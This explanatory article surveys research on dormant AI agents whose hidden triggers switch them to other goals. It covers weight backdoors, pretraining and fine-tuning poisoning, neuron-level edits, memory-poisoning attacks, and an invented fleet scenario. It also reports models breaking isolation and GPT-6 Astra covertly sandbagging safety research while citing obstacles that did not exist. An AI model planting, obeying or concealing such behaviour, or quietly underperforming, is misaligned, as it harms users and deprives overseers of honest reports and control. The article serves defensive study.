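# Dormant deployed AI agents that switch objectives on an external trigger

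## What is a dormant AI agent, and what would it mean to switch it?

A dormant AI agent is a deployed AI system that does its ordinary work while carrying a hidden rule to switch to a different objective when an outside signal meets a set condition. The subject draws on computer security, where programs with hidden conditions are an old problem, and on AI safety, where researchers ask how well good behaviour in testing predicts good behaviour later. It matters more now that companies give language model agents access to files, mail and servers, and run many copies of the same agent. If every copy carries the same rule, one signal could switch all of them. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, analysed that possibility under the name "Order 66", after a fictional command that turns a trusted army on the people it protected. Each step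 in this scenario has some precedent, mostly from laboratories, but Matsuoka found no public case of the full sequence in evidence up to 5 August 2026.

### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own takes in text and gives back text. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that its output becomes actions such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The software that connects them is called the harness. It supplies the model with prompts, memory, tools, credentials and permissions, and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes this as Agent = Model + Harness.

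*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines a harness as a system with a loop in which the model reasons, acts and observes; an interface to tools; some management of the model's context, the text it can see at a given moment; and at least one control that works even when the model does not cooperate. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) divides the harness into eight parts. This finer division is more useful for security because it separates the parts that feed text to the model, where a rule could be hidden, from the parts that limit what any rule can do. The limiting parts are the sandbox, which restricts access to files and networks, and the permission model, which determines which actions need a person's approval.

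The same model can behave very differently in different harnesses. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of 50 programming tasks in which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one coding harness and 12% in another. Safety results can change too. After OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during cybersecurity tests in July 2026, the company built a new evaluation of how readily they attack systems outside the task. In that one evaluation, the measured tendency could fall more than 100-fold under a production harness and system prompt. So a model that behaved well in one harness needs further testing for use in another.

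OpenClaw is a convenient example of a harness, since its code and documentation are public. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published it in November 2025. It runs on the user's own machine or server, connects to an outside model such as Claude, GPT or DeepSeek, and takes requests through messaging apps like Signal and Telegram. For each turn of work, OpenClaw prepares the choice of model, the login credentials, the session transcript, the workspace, and the rules for the sandbox and tools. An agent of this kind also keeps running when nobody is talking to it, as Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* points out about the agents that this research group deployed. (One trap for readers of the documentation: in OpenClaw's *Agent harness plugins*, "agent harness" means only the low-level component that executes one prepared turn. In the wider sense, the whole of OpenClaw is a harness.)

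### Memory, extensions and fleets

The model inside OpenClaw remembers nothing between sessions except what the harness has saved to disk. OpenClaw keeps most of this memory as plain text files. One file holds long-term facts and decisions, an optional one holds the user's preferences, and both normally load at the start of a session. Dated daily notes hold the working detail, which the agent can search. Anyone with access to the workspace can open these files in a text editor. OpenClaw's *Memory architecture* makes this a principle, listing "no hidden state" first among its rules. But few owners read their agent's notes line by line.

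An extension gives an agent new abilities without changing the model. Some extensions are skills, which are folders of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, for how and when to use the agent's tools. Others are plugins, which are packages that add functions to the harness and may include skills. A tool server is a separate program that provides tools to agents, commonly through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

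According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, an extension, or skill, in the shared folder is visible by default to every agent on that installation, and one command updates all the shared skills from ClawHub, the project's public registry. The same documentation warns users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes ClawHub as a critical link in the software supply chain for agents because skills have broad access to the local system.

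A fleet is a set of running agents that share a model, a harness, an extension or a store of memory. A single change to whatever they share, whether helpful or harmful, can reach all of them.

### Implant, trigger and dormancy

Conditional rules are a normal feature of AI agents. OpenClaw's *Standing intents* describes a feature that lets an owner tell an agent, for example, to bring up the rollback plan whenever someone mentions a launch. The harness stores the rule in a database, outside the model's context, and checks incoming messages for the rule's keywords. When a message matches, the harness adds the instruction to the model's context in a block that the user does not see. By default, the rule covers only the channel and sender it came from, fires at most three times with a day between firings, and expires after 90 days. The owner can list and cancel these rules.

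An implant has the same if-then form, but it is hidden from the people who run the agent. It is a weight backdoor if the rule is in the weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a stored-state implant if the rule is anywhere else (memory, retrieved documents, extensions or settings). *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that an audit of memory across sessions can catch a rule that someone wrote into memory, whereas a rule in the weights leaves no trace there.

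The trigger is the input or circumstance that makes the implant act, and activation is the moment it acts. Dormancy is the period before activation, when the implant is present but the agent's behaviour looks normal. Retasking means turning a working agent to an objective its operator did not set. Matsuoka adds two tests for calling something an implant. It should be latent, meaning that it changes what the agent will do in future but stays inactive under ordinary observation. It should also be durable, meaning that clearing the current conversation does not remove it.

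Matsuoka writes the idea as a conditional policy, where a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. In a condensed notation, with *s* for the whole situation the agent is in, it reads:

$$
\pi_{\theta}(a \mid s) = \bigl(1 - T(s)\bigr)\,\pi_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) + T(s)\,\pi_{\text{other}}(a \mid s)
$$

The left side is the probability that the agent takes action *a*, given the model's weights *θ* and the situation *s*. The situation has four parts: the current input *x*; the environment *e*, such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions; the stored memory or configuration *m*; and the state and policy of the harness *h*. The trigger predicate *T* is a function of these four parts and equals 0 or 1. When *T* is 0, the second term vanishes and the agent follows the benign policy; when *T* is 1, the first term vanishes and the agent follows the other policy. A weight backdoor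 puts this switch mainly in *θ*, while a stored-state implant produces it through *m*, *e* or *h* and leaves the weights unchanged.

Because *T* takes in more than the latest message, a trigger can be many things besides a secret password:

- a fixed phrase, or an ordinary-looking combination of topics in one message;
- a date, as in the 2024 Sleeper Agents experiment, where the model's behaviour depended on the year stated in the prompt;
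- the place of deployment, such as a particular organisation, country or language;
- the content of a tool result, web page, email or document;
- the set of tools or permissions that the agent finds itself with;
- a state that builds up over many turns of a conversation.

Testing a model in a chat window varies *x* and leaves the rest nearly fixed. Several triggers on the list could never appear in such a test, and Matsuoka concludes that chat testing cannot certify the same model inside a different harness.

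Whoever plants the implant wants the agent to follow the second policy reliably when *T* is 1, to be as useful as normal when *T* is 0, and to have few accidental activations, in which the implanted behaviour appears although nobody has sent the trigger. The standard measure of reliability is the attack success rate, the share of triggered trials in which the implanted behaviour appears. The person who plants the implant need not be the person who triggers it. A model developer, someone who fine-tuned the model later, or the maintainer of a popular skill could plant it, and a stranger could discover the trigger afterwards.

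The formula leaves out consequences, which depend on what the agent is allowed to do. The same rule produces nothing worse than odd text in a model without tools, and it fails in a read-only sandbox. OpenClaw includes a tool for running shell commands, and its sandbox is off by default, so the rule could change or delete files there wherever the host machine allows it.

### An invented fleet

Marlow Freight is an invented logistics company. In January it installs 200 coding agents that share a model, a harness, a popular skill for preparing software releases, and a memory of lessons learned. Of these, 120 run on developers' laptops, where they propose changes and a person approves each command. Another 60 run unattended on the servers that build and test the company's software, and 20 administer its cloud accounts. There is an implant in the model, the skill or the memory, and the three cases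 look the same to a developer.

From February to July the agents do good work, completing about 5,000 tasks each working day. Marlow's security staff keep a baseline of which commands the agents normally run, which machines they contact and how much they change, and nothing departs from it. How strongly this record suggests that the fleet is clean depends on the trigger. If ordinary work met the trigger condition by chance once in 100,000 tasks, the probability that it would never occur in roughly 650,000 tasks would be about 0.15%. If ordinary work met it once in 100 million tasks, that probability would be above 99%. If the trigger is a date in August, the record from February to July is no evidence that the fleet is clean. And if an implanted agent's benign policy exactly matches a clean agent's policy, both agents are equally likely to produce any given log in which *T* stayed at 0.

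On a Tuesday in August, an ordinary-looking incident report that meets the trigger condition arrives in the company's ticket system. That day 140 agents read it and 110 of them switch, an attack success rate of about 79%. Their new objective is to copy private code to an outside address and delete backups. Of the 110, 62 run on laptops, where developers see a strange command and refuse it. The other 48 run on build servers or hold cloud credentials, and no one reviews their actions first. Marlow's monitors show a behavioural discontinuity, an abrupt change from the fleet's past behaviour.

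### What else could explain the switch

The security staff now have the logs and a copy of the report, but don't know of any implant. The report alone may have switched the agents through prompt injection, in which a model treats text in a document, email or web page as an instruction and acts on it. Chu sorts attacks by the time between installation and harm. For a plain injection that time is zero, because the instruction arrives and takes effect in the same call to the model. One way to check whether the report was enough is to show it repeatedly to clean agents with the same tools, the original weights and an empty memory. If they switch too, the text contained the whole instruction. If only Marlow's agents switch, part of the cause was already inside them. However, an injection becomes a stored-state implant once an agent saves the injected text to memory and loads it again in later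 sessions.

Malware can also wait for a signal. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *logic bomb* as code that someone deliberately inserts into a system to start a malicious function when specified conditions hold. A logic bomb is a program that runs regardless of how the model interprets the situation, whereas an implant consists of trained weights or stored instructions and takes effect through the model's response to them. Matsuoka describes malicious code as easier to detect with existing supply-chain scanners. Marlow's release skill could contain a logic bomb or an implant, because a skill can hold both scripts and instructions.

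An agent can also change slowly, through drift. If it learns from a skewed stream of experience, it may end up behaving very differently from how it began, without anyone having planted anything. In Chu's classification, drift has no discrete payload or triggering event, and it shows only in statistics gathered over hundreds of sessions. A trigger that depends on accumulated state could be mistaken for drift, since both depend on the agent's history, but a trigger has a threshold, and behaviour changes abruptly when the agent crosses it. Drift does not easily explain why 110 agents at Marlow changed on one day after reading one document.

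The last candidate is Marlow itself. When an operator installs a new model or rewrites the standing instructions, a whole fleet can change within an hour, and this may look more abrupt on a monitor than an attack would. An open update differs in that someone with authority made the change and left a record of it.

Two practices weaken that test. In what security researchers call a rug pull, a tool changes after the operator has vetted it but remains trusted. The bad behaviour arrives with the new version, so nothing was dormant, yet the fleet's history would look much like Marlow's. Agents have also begun to edit their own harnesses. OpenClaw, for example, lets an agent write and revise its own skills, and each change is announced, takes effect immediately and can be reversed. Gertler and colleagues propose a standard record of which model ran in which harness, including changes during a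 run. With such a record, Marlow's staff could at least check whether anything they know about changed before that Tuesday.

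## Can a dormant rule be built into a model's weights?

A record of versions would not help Marlow's staff if the rule had been in the model since January. Since 2024 several research groups have shown that a model can hold such a rule in its weights and still pass ordinary tests. They planted the rule themselves, in models they trained or altered for the purpose. None of them found a backdoor in a model as its developer had released it, so their results show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone has done it.

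### The Sleeper Agents experiment

Most of this work builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), an experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic. They had two threats in mind. The first was model poisoning, where someone with access to the training process deliberately builds in a backdoor. The second, which researchers usually call deceptive alignment, needs no attacker. Training might accidentally give a model an objective that its developers did not intend, and also teach it that good behaviour protects this objective from correction. Such a model would behave well while its input looked like training or testing, and differently once the input looked like real use.

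Researchers had no naturally occurring example of deceptive alignment to study, so Hubinger and colleagues trained conditional behaviour into models and tested whether safety training would remove it. In one set-up, the prompt stated the year, and the model wrote secure code for one year and deliberately insecure code for the next. In the other, the model answered normally unless the prompt contained a marker for deployment, in which case it replied with a hostile sentence.

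The researchers tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, then train the model against what they find. The conditional behaviour survived all three in the largest models, while smaller models lost more of it. It also lasted better in models that had learned to reason in writing about deceiving their trainers, even in versions that no longer wrote the reasoning out. Adversarial training partly backfired, because the models stopped misbehaving on the testers' prompts but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

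The formula for a conditional policy helps explain this. If the trigger never appears in training, *T* is 0 in every example, and only the benign policy produces answers to reward or correct. Training then doesn't correct the other policy directly, though it may weaken it as a side effect because both policies depend on the same weights.

The experiment is fairly direct evidence for the poisoning threat, since an attacker would do roughly what the researchers did. It is much weaker evidence for deceptive alignment, because it showed that a waiting policy can persist once a model has it but did not show whether ordinary training ever produces one. A policy that arose by accident might also be more entangled with the rest of the model's behaviour than a planted one, and respond differently to the same safety training. The models also had no tools and could only write text.

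### How much poisoned data does it take?

Hubinger and colleagues controlled all of their models' later training, which an outsider would not. But an outsider can publish web pages, and pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, uses enormous amounts of text from the public web. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of that text. If so, large models would be safer, because their training sets are so big that an attacker would have to write an impractical amount to reach that percentage.

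Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights). The training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents written to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

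The same pattern appeared in two other tests. In one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German. In the other, a chat model learned to comply with harmful requests through fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a finished model. In both tests, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, so a large training set does not seem to protect a model by diluting the poison.

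Gibberish is a very easy target, so this result does not show that 250 documents can plant a sleeper agent. The model does not have to choose an action or fit it to a task, and almost any nonsense counts. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before the model became an assistant. When they continued to train the language-switching model on clean text, the attack success rate slowly fell, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They did not find a rule that predicts how long a backdoor lasts.

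Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, extended the experiment to a working agent. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. They then trained each model in three further stages, using only clean data, to act as an agent that issues shell commands. The attacker in this design has no access after pretraining.

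The backdoor survived three stages of clean training. One trigger was a string of characters so rare that somebody would have to place it where the agent would read it. The other was a file path containing a particular company's name, which a user at that company might well type without any help from an attacker. In the largest model, the path made the agent issue the attacker's command in 92.7% of test cases, and the rare string did so in 10.5%. The path had little effect straight after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent works. Its success rate reached 92.0% after the first stage of clean training and barely changed after the next two, at 91.3% and 92.7%. On a standard set of shell tasks without a trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the command, and they did about as well as clean agents on tests of general ability.

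There is a catch in the 92.7%. Hu and colleagues ran each test case 32 times and counted it as a success if the command appeared at least once. If every case carried the same risk, a chance of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce that figure:

$$
1 - (1 - 0.08)^{32} \approx 0.93
$$

The 32-attempt figure applies to an attacker who can wait while many agents meet the trigger on many days. It would greatly overestimate how many of Marlow's 140 agents would switch after reading one report once, so the single-attempt rate is the one to use for that estimate.

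The experiment also used much more poison than the gibberish experiment. The poison made up 0.1% of the text, or roughly half a million documents. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, down to 2,500 short documents, which contain about as many tokens as the 250 longer ones that Souly and colleagues used. With that smallest amount, the agent issued the command in 1.4% of cases, again counting one hit in 32. This was a single training run with the weaker of the two triggers, so it does not settle what a small dose could do with the stronger one. The result does suggest that it takes more poison to make an agent perform an action than to make a text generator produce gibberish.

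Larger models may instead be more vulnerable. With the ordinary-looking trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the largest. Hu and colleagues expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but they are extrapolating from three small models, and commercial developers often add a stage of training on selected high-quality text that the experiment left out. The experiment also planted only one fixed command. It is still unknown whether pretraining could plant a more flexible behaviour, such as a rule to introduce a different subtle flaw into each program an agent edits.

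### Agents that act and keep quiet about it

An attacker who fine-tunes and publishes a model has much more control over the result than one who poisons the web, which gives little. The published model can readily find users, because anyone can download an open-weight model, adapt it to a special job and upload the new version to a public hub, where people choose among thousands of versions largely by their test scores.

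*Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, March 2026) used this route to make tool-using agents take a harmful action that depended on the date, then send the user an innocent reply. *SilentCall*, published by the same four researchers in September 2026, reports a fuller set of measurements. Its test case is a software assistant that does its job correctly until a chosen year, then keeps doing it but also sends the user's credentials to an outside address.

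The experiments tested models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 untriggered requests. The poisoned models leaked the credentials on at least 99.6% of the triggered requests and at most 0.6% of the others. A control model, trained in the same way but without the poisoned half of the data, never leaked them and was about as accurate on ordinary requests as the poisoned models. On a wider set of 18 benchmarks, the larger poisoned models matched the original model they came from, while the smaller ones lost about six points.

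At the standard setting, none of the poisoned models' replies mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original model the same upload in its own record of actions, more than 90% of its replies mentioned it. The poisoned models had therefore learned to leave it out. After months of good results, an owner may naturally stop reviewing individual commands and read only the agent's summary of its work. That summary would look the same before and after the switch.

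In 161 training runs on the smaller model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned conversations produced a reliable backdoor, however small the clean part of the data was. Just above that number, the outcome depended partly on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random starting point had attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%. When the poisoned conversations outnumbered the clean ones, accidental activation became common. Of the 27 working backdoors from such runs, 20 activated on more than 2% of requests that didn't contain the trigger, and an alert user could notice that without knowing the trigger.

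The near-perfect success rate should be treated with some caution because the test requests came from the same generated collection as the training data, and the hidden action was always the same command. The publisher also had complete control over the training. The experiment is a good demonstration that a stranger's fine-tuned model can behave like this, but it provides no evidence about the models that large developers release themselves.

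An implant can also do more than repeat one fixed command. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes Back-Reveal, an attack triggered by one to five ordinary words from a field such as medicine or streaming. A user who works in that field supplies the trigger by asking a normal question. The agent then searches its session memory for personal information and sends it out disguised as a routine document search.

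Back-Reveal is unusual because the attacker's server replies to the agent. The server compares the data it has received with a list of what is still missing, and its reply leads the agent to ask the user follow-up questions. Over several turns, the user may volunteer the rest. The weights therefore need to hold only the rule for contacting the server, and the attacker can decide on later steps after the switch. This makes the attack closer to retasking than a single planted command is. The researchers had again fine-tuned the models themselves, and the attack depends on a harness that gives the agent both stored personal information and an external connection.

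### Coding agents in the harnesses people use

Most of these tests used simplified settings. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers turned to coding agents. In *Trained to betray*, a post on the company's security blog, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned that poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can each let an attacker run code on the user's machine. In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), from Northeastern University and Microsoft, measured how well such attacks work.

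The researchers fine-tuned two open-weight models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to make a harmful tool call when a trigger appeared in something the agent read while working. Depending on the version, the agent deleted its working files, leaked the commands the user typed, or opened the machine to remote access. They then tested the agents on tasks like those in the training data and on five public code repositories not covered in training.

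On the familiar tasks, attack success rates ran from 85.9% to 100%. On the unfamiliar repositories, average success was between 32.7% and 63.4% when the training data contained one poisoned example for every four clean ones, and between 84.1% and 94.8% with one for every two. An attacker who tested only on familiar material would have greatly overestimated how well the smaller dose worked, and published figures from such tests may be overestimates too. Both doses are far higher proportions of poison than in the pretraining experiments. They fit an attacker who assembles the whole training set and publishes the result, but someone who can only slip in a few documents would struggle to reach them. The rule never activated accidentally in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, action and dose, and did so 5% of the time on average in the other.

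The poisoned training at first made the models worse at their normal work. The smaller model's average score on a set of terminal tasks fell from 31.0% to 24.1%. A short further round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks raised it to 35.6%, higher than before the attack, and the backdoor still had a success rate of 96.2%. A user comparing models on these tasks alone could therefore have preferred the backdoored one, although it stayed slightly below its original score on a second benchmark of real software problems. The result agrees with the finding in *Sleeper Agents* and by Hu and colleagues that more training on good behaviour does little to remove a rule if the training never includes its trigger.

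The poisoned examples came from one harness, Anthropic's Claude Code. Syros and colleagues ran the same models, without changes, in two others: Pi, which is open source, and OpenAI's Codex. The attack success rates were:

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 billion parameters | 97.0% | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| 9 billion parameters | 91.0% | 77.0% | 63.0% |

Codex has the agent issue shell commands in a different form from the other two harnesses. This probably explains most of its lower figures, because the agent has to produce the harmful action in a form that the harness will accept.

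The researchers then built a version that was meant to work only when the model saw the trigger and had access to a tool that Claude Code offers and the other harnesses do not. With the tool present, the two models acted on the trigger in 62.8% and 95.0% of trials. When the researchers removed the tool or moved the models to Pi, neither model acted on it. Matsuoka had argued that a chat test cannot certify a model for use inside a harness, and this result extends the argument to tests in a different harness from the one the model will run in. Marlow could run a downloaded model in a test harness, show it the exact incident report that will arrive in August, and see nothing unusual.

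The rule carried over to unfamiliar repositories almost only in models whose written reasoning acknowledged the trigger, so defenders reading that reasoning would have had a chance to catch it. But other researchers have built poisoned models whose reasoning looks innocent.

### Editing a finished model

All these methods require the attacker to train the model. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Lazare, veni foras* that a much smaller intervention can be enough. Their method, Lazarus, changes only a few neurons in a finished model, fewer than ten. A neuron is a small unit inside the model that contributes to the choice of the next word, and a single layer can contain more than 12,000 of them. The edited neurons had made almost no difference to the model's ordinary output. An AI agent, Claude Code running the model Opus 4.5, had come up with the central idea on its own in February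 2026. The researchers informed security teams at Microsoft and elsewhere and spent the next months testing it.

In Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model made for terminal work, edits to seven neurons produced the planted command in at least 98.8% of triggered trajectories (records of an agent's steps on one task), even when the researchers had only 23 example trajectories to fit the edit. In the larger Qwen3.6-27B, edits to six neurons succeeded in 51.0% of triggered trajectories with 23 examples and 83.7% with about 2,400. The paper's summary calls the larger model "equally vulnerable", which seems too strong for these figures. Neither model produced the command in any untriggered trajectory, but the test, with a couple of thousand such trajectories for Nemotron, was too small to rule out rare accidental activation across a large fleet.

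These numbers also measure something narrower than the ones from *Kerkoporta*. For the main results, Zeng and colleagues used recorded trajectories to check whether the edited model would predict each part of a harmless test command, given the correct parts before it. A live agent has to produce the whole command itself, in the right format, and the harness has to execute it. Format alone made a large difference. A single edit to Qwen3.6-27B, meant to work in several harnesses, reached 74.8% in one, 26.2% in another, and 40.0% in a third with a previously unseen format.

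A buyer who had never seen the original model's scores would have no reason to suspect the edit from ordinary use. On a benchmark of 88 terminal tasks, the clean Qwen model solved 41 and each of two edited versions solved 37. The edited versions scored the same or slightly lower on competition mathematics. Differences of this size could easily be chance, since each model attempted each terminal task only once. Inspecting the weights is a more promising way to find the edit, because it leaves unusual patterns that a detector can often recognize.

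A planted command of a few words can fetch and start a much longer program, so the small number of edited neurons does little to limit the damage.

Most users are protected for now because an attacker has to be able to change the stored weights. Microsoft had not seen attackers use Lazarus, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). But the company pointed out that attackers could gain access to the weights through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, which would put models developed in-house at risk as well as downloaded ones. Marlow therefore needs a trustworthy developer and also needs the copy on its servers to be the one that the developer made.

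### Conditional behaviour that nobody planted

Someone planted each of the backdoors described so far. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) describes a case that no one planted. The company's staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did poor work on safety research without admitting it. For example, it dropped solutions that were working or reported obstacles that did not exist. To test this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks that differed only in their stated purpose. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was to advance AI capabilities, and about 10% when it was safety research. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed practically no difference.

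This looks like a trigger because a feature of the input unrelated to the task's difficulty changed what the model did, and the model did not disclose the change. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed it. Every copy of GPT-6 Astra has the same weights, so a whole fleet would share the tendency, just as it would share a deliberately implanted rule.

This behaviour still differs from a dormant objective. Nobody hid the condition, and no outsider was waiting to send a signal. The behaviour could appear whenever someone assigned the model safety research, so it was not dormant. The change was also smaller and much harder to detect. The poisoned models in *SilentCall* went from almost never leaking credentials to almost always doing so, which a handful of triggered trials would expose. A tester would need close to 500 graded items under each description to have a good chance of detecting a drop from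 16% to 10%, assuming the items were independent of each other.

Above all, there is no sign that the model switched to a second objective the way Marlow's agents did. The drop was associated with ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, for example, and OpenAI conceded that for many of them it would arguably have been right to refuse openly. A model that quietly does a bad job of something it might properly have refused is still a real problem for anyone relying on its research.

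The case bears on the second of the two threats in *Sleeper Agents*. It shows that ordinary training can produce covert, context-dependent behaviour that nobody intended. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Deceptive alignment would require considerably more. The model would need to hold the same objective across tasks and behave well to protect it until testing is over.

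## Can a clean agent acquire a dormant rule after deployment?

An agent with sound weights can also acquire a dormant rule without anyone changing the model, if it saves an outsider's text and later loads it as part of its own notes.

Suppose a build agent at Marlow reads a supplier's web page in March to learn how a software library works. The page also contains a line that looks like company policy, saying that files from retired projects should go to a certain outside archive. When the task is over, the agent saves this instruction to the shared memory as a lesson learned. Nothing happens for five months because nobody retires a project. In August a developer asks an agent to retire one. The harness searches the memory for related notes, finds this one and adds it to the model's context, and the agent sends the files to the archive. The developer made an ordinary request, and by then the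 web page may no longer exist.

In the formula for a conditional policy, the rule sits in the stored memory *m*, and the harness's search largely decides when the model sees it, so any request that is similar enough to the note can act as the trigger. The attack has to get through three stages:

$$
P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{written}) \times P(\text{used} \mid \text{written and retrieved})
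$$

### From poisoned databases to ordinary documents

*AgentPoison* (2024) was an early demonstration, on three agents, that an attacker can plant this kind of backdoor without training the model. The attacker put poisoned records into an agent's memory or knowledge base, then searched for a trigger that would make the agent retrieve them. Retrieval systems commonly turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together, and pick the records nearest to the request. Any request containing the trigger was placed in a small, separate region where the poisoned records were nearest.

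That attacker needed access to the database, which most outsiders don't have. Later attacks needed less access. With MINJA, one of the attacks in Chu's survey, attackers got their records into memory 98.2% of the time just by sending queries to the agent.

In sleeper memory poisoning, the attacker controls only a document that the user happens to give the assistant. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested whether such a document could make the assistant save a false memory about the user, for example that the user always wants exported files uploaded to a particular address. The study paired documents from 15 kinds of source, such as news articles, legal filings and code, with 700 false memories, of which 500 concerned opinions, preferences and conversation and 200 concerned actions with tools.

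When models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of the conversational tests and 91.5% of the action tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. The rates were lower for every model when a separate program decided what to remember, falling to 75.0% and 46.5% for GPT-5.5. The rates also depended on how the harness presented documents and memory tools. GPT-5.5 saved false memories less often in harnesses modelled on Claude's and Gemini's than in its own.

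The researchers then mixed the false memories with harmless ones and started new sessions without the original document. In the action tests, requests on a related topic retrieved the false memory 94% to 98% of the time. Once the memory was in context, agents acted on it in 60% to 89% of sessions, depending on the model. For requests on unrelated topics, retrieval fell to between 13% and 18%, and use to between 6% and 17%.

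Multiplying these rates for separate stages can mislead. For GPT-5.4 on related requests, the product is about 79%, but when Pulipaka and colleagues linked the stages, the rates in the action tests ranged from 3% to 66% across models. On unrelated requests, they ranged from 0% to 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well mainly because it rarely saved the false memory. It still acted on 60% of the false memories it retrieved for related requests, so rarely saving them would help much less if they had entered memory some other way.

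The attack also worked in the ordinary web interfaces of ChatGPT and Claude, succeeding in 24 of 25 attempts on each. The researchers had picked these attempts from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result confirms that real products are vulnerable but doesn't measure how often a new attack would work.

### Which requests set it off?

The false memories in that experiment were mostly preferences and instructions. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Plant, Persist, Trigger*, compared several kinds of planted content in several places. Their benchmark has 1,896 cases and simulates the agent's tools. In the main test, the agent meets the hostile text during one request, and a harmless second request may set it off. The average attack success rates across seven models were:

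| Planted content | Within the same request | Later, from the conversation history | Later, from memory | Later, from a skill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A dormant instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction to ask the user for missing details, then misuse them | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

Only the last two columns are about stored-state implants, since clearing the conversation removes anything that exists only in its history.

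A model's resistance to ordinary prompt injection was a poor predictor of its resistance when the instruction returned later. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed a hostile instruction within the same request in 6.2% of cases, but in 92.6% when the instruction came back as part of a skill. Marlow could therefore infer little from a vendor's good score on a standard injection test about how its agents would act on their own notes.

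False facts are hard to catch because the agent does what the user asked. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete a discontinued product from an online shop, and the agent used the right tool with a product number that the attacker had supplied. This is not quite retasking, since the agent never takes up a new objective, but it may be enough for an attacker who only wants something deleted.

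A dormant instruction saved to an agent's memory can still work after a first attempt to trigger it fails. Li and colleagues studied cases where Qwen3.5-Plus had saved such an instruction, and retried each failed attack with one more trigger in a fresh session. This raised the share of cases where the attack had succeeded from 41.0% to 85.6%, with no new hostile text. They also tested two models with working file, database and web tools in OpenCode, a real agent framework, where the attack's overall success rates were 40.0% and 39.3%.

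A rule can stay dormant only because nobody has asked for the kind of action it applies to. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), agents saved a fake compliance rule about copying emails to an outside auditor. After two unrelated sessions, the user asked them to draft a status email. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never sent anything to the attacker in 40 runs each, but they almost never sent any email at all, because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong asked for the email to be sent, GPT-5.4 sent it to the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. A tester who ran only the first experiment could easily have concluded that all three models had ignored the rule.

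### How long does a planted note last?

None of these experiments lasted for months, but the passage of time hardly matters for a note in a text file. Whether the note still affects the model depends on whether anything edits the file and how much else the model has to attend to.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, used a harness that loads its whole memory file in every session. It also wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default to carry out a list of standing tasks, to which an attacker can add an entry. Across five models and five follow-up rounds, the rate at which planted entries took effect did not steadily decline, which makes sense because each round started with the same file. For the memory-based attacks, the follow-up request was also the same each time and always relevant to the planted entry, so their rates are an upper limit for a user who asks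 about many different things.

Harnesses that search their memory gave a different result. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed one poisoned tool result through five memory systems. When the memory started empty and all the tasks were of one type, the planted behaviour appeared in 8% to 46% of later tasks, depending on the memory system and the wording of the planted text. The range fell to 0–5.3% when the tasks were of several types and the memory already held about 50 sessions of harmless conversation.

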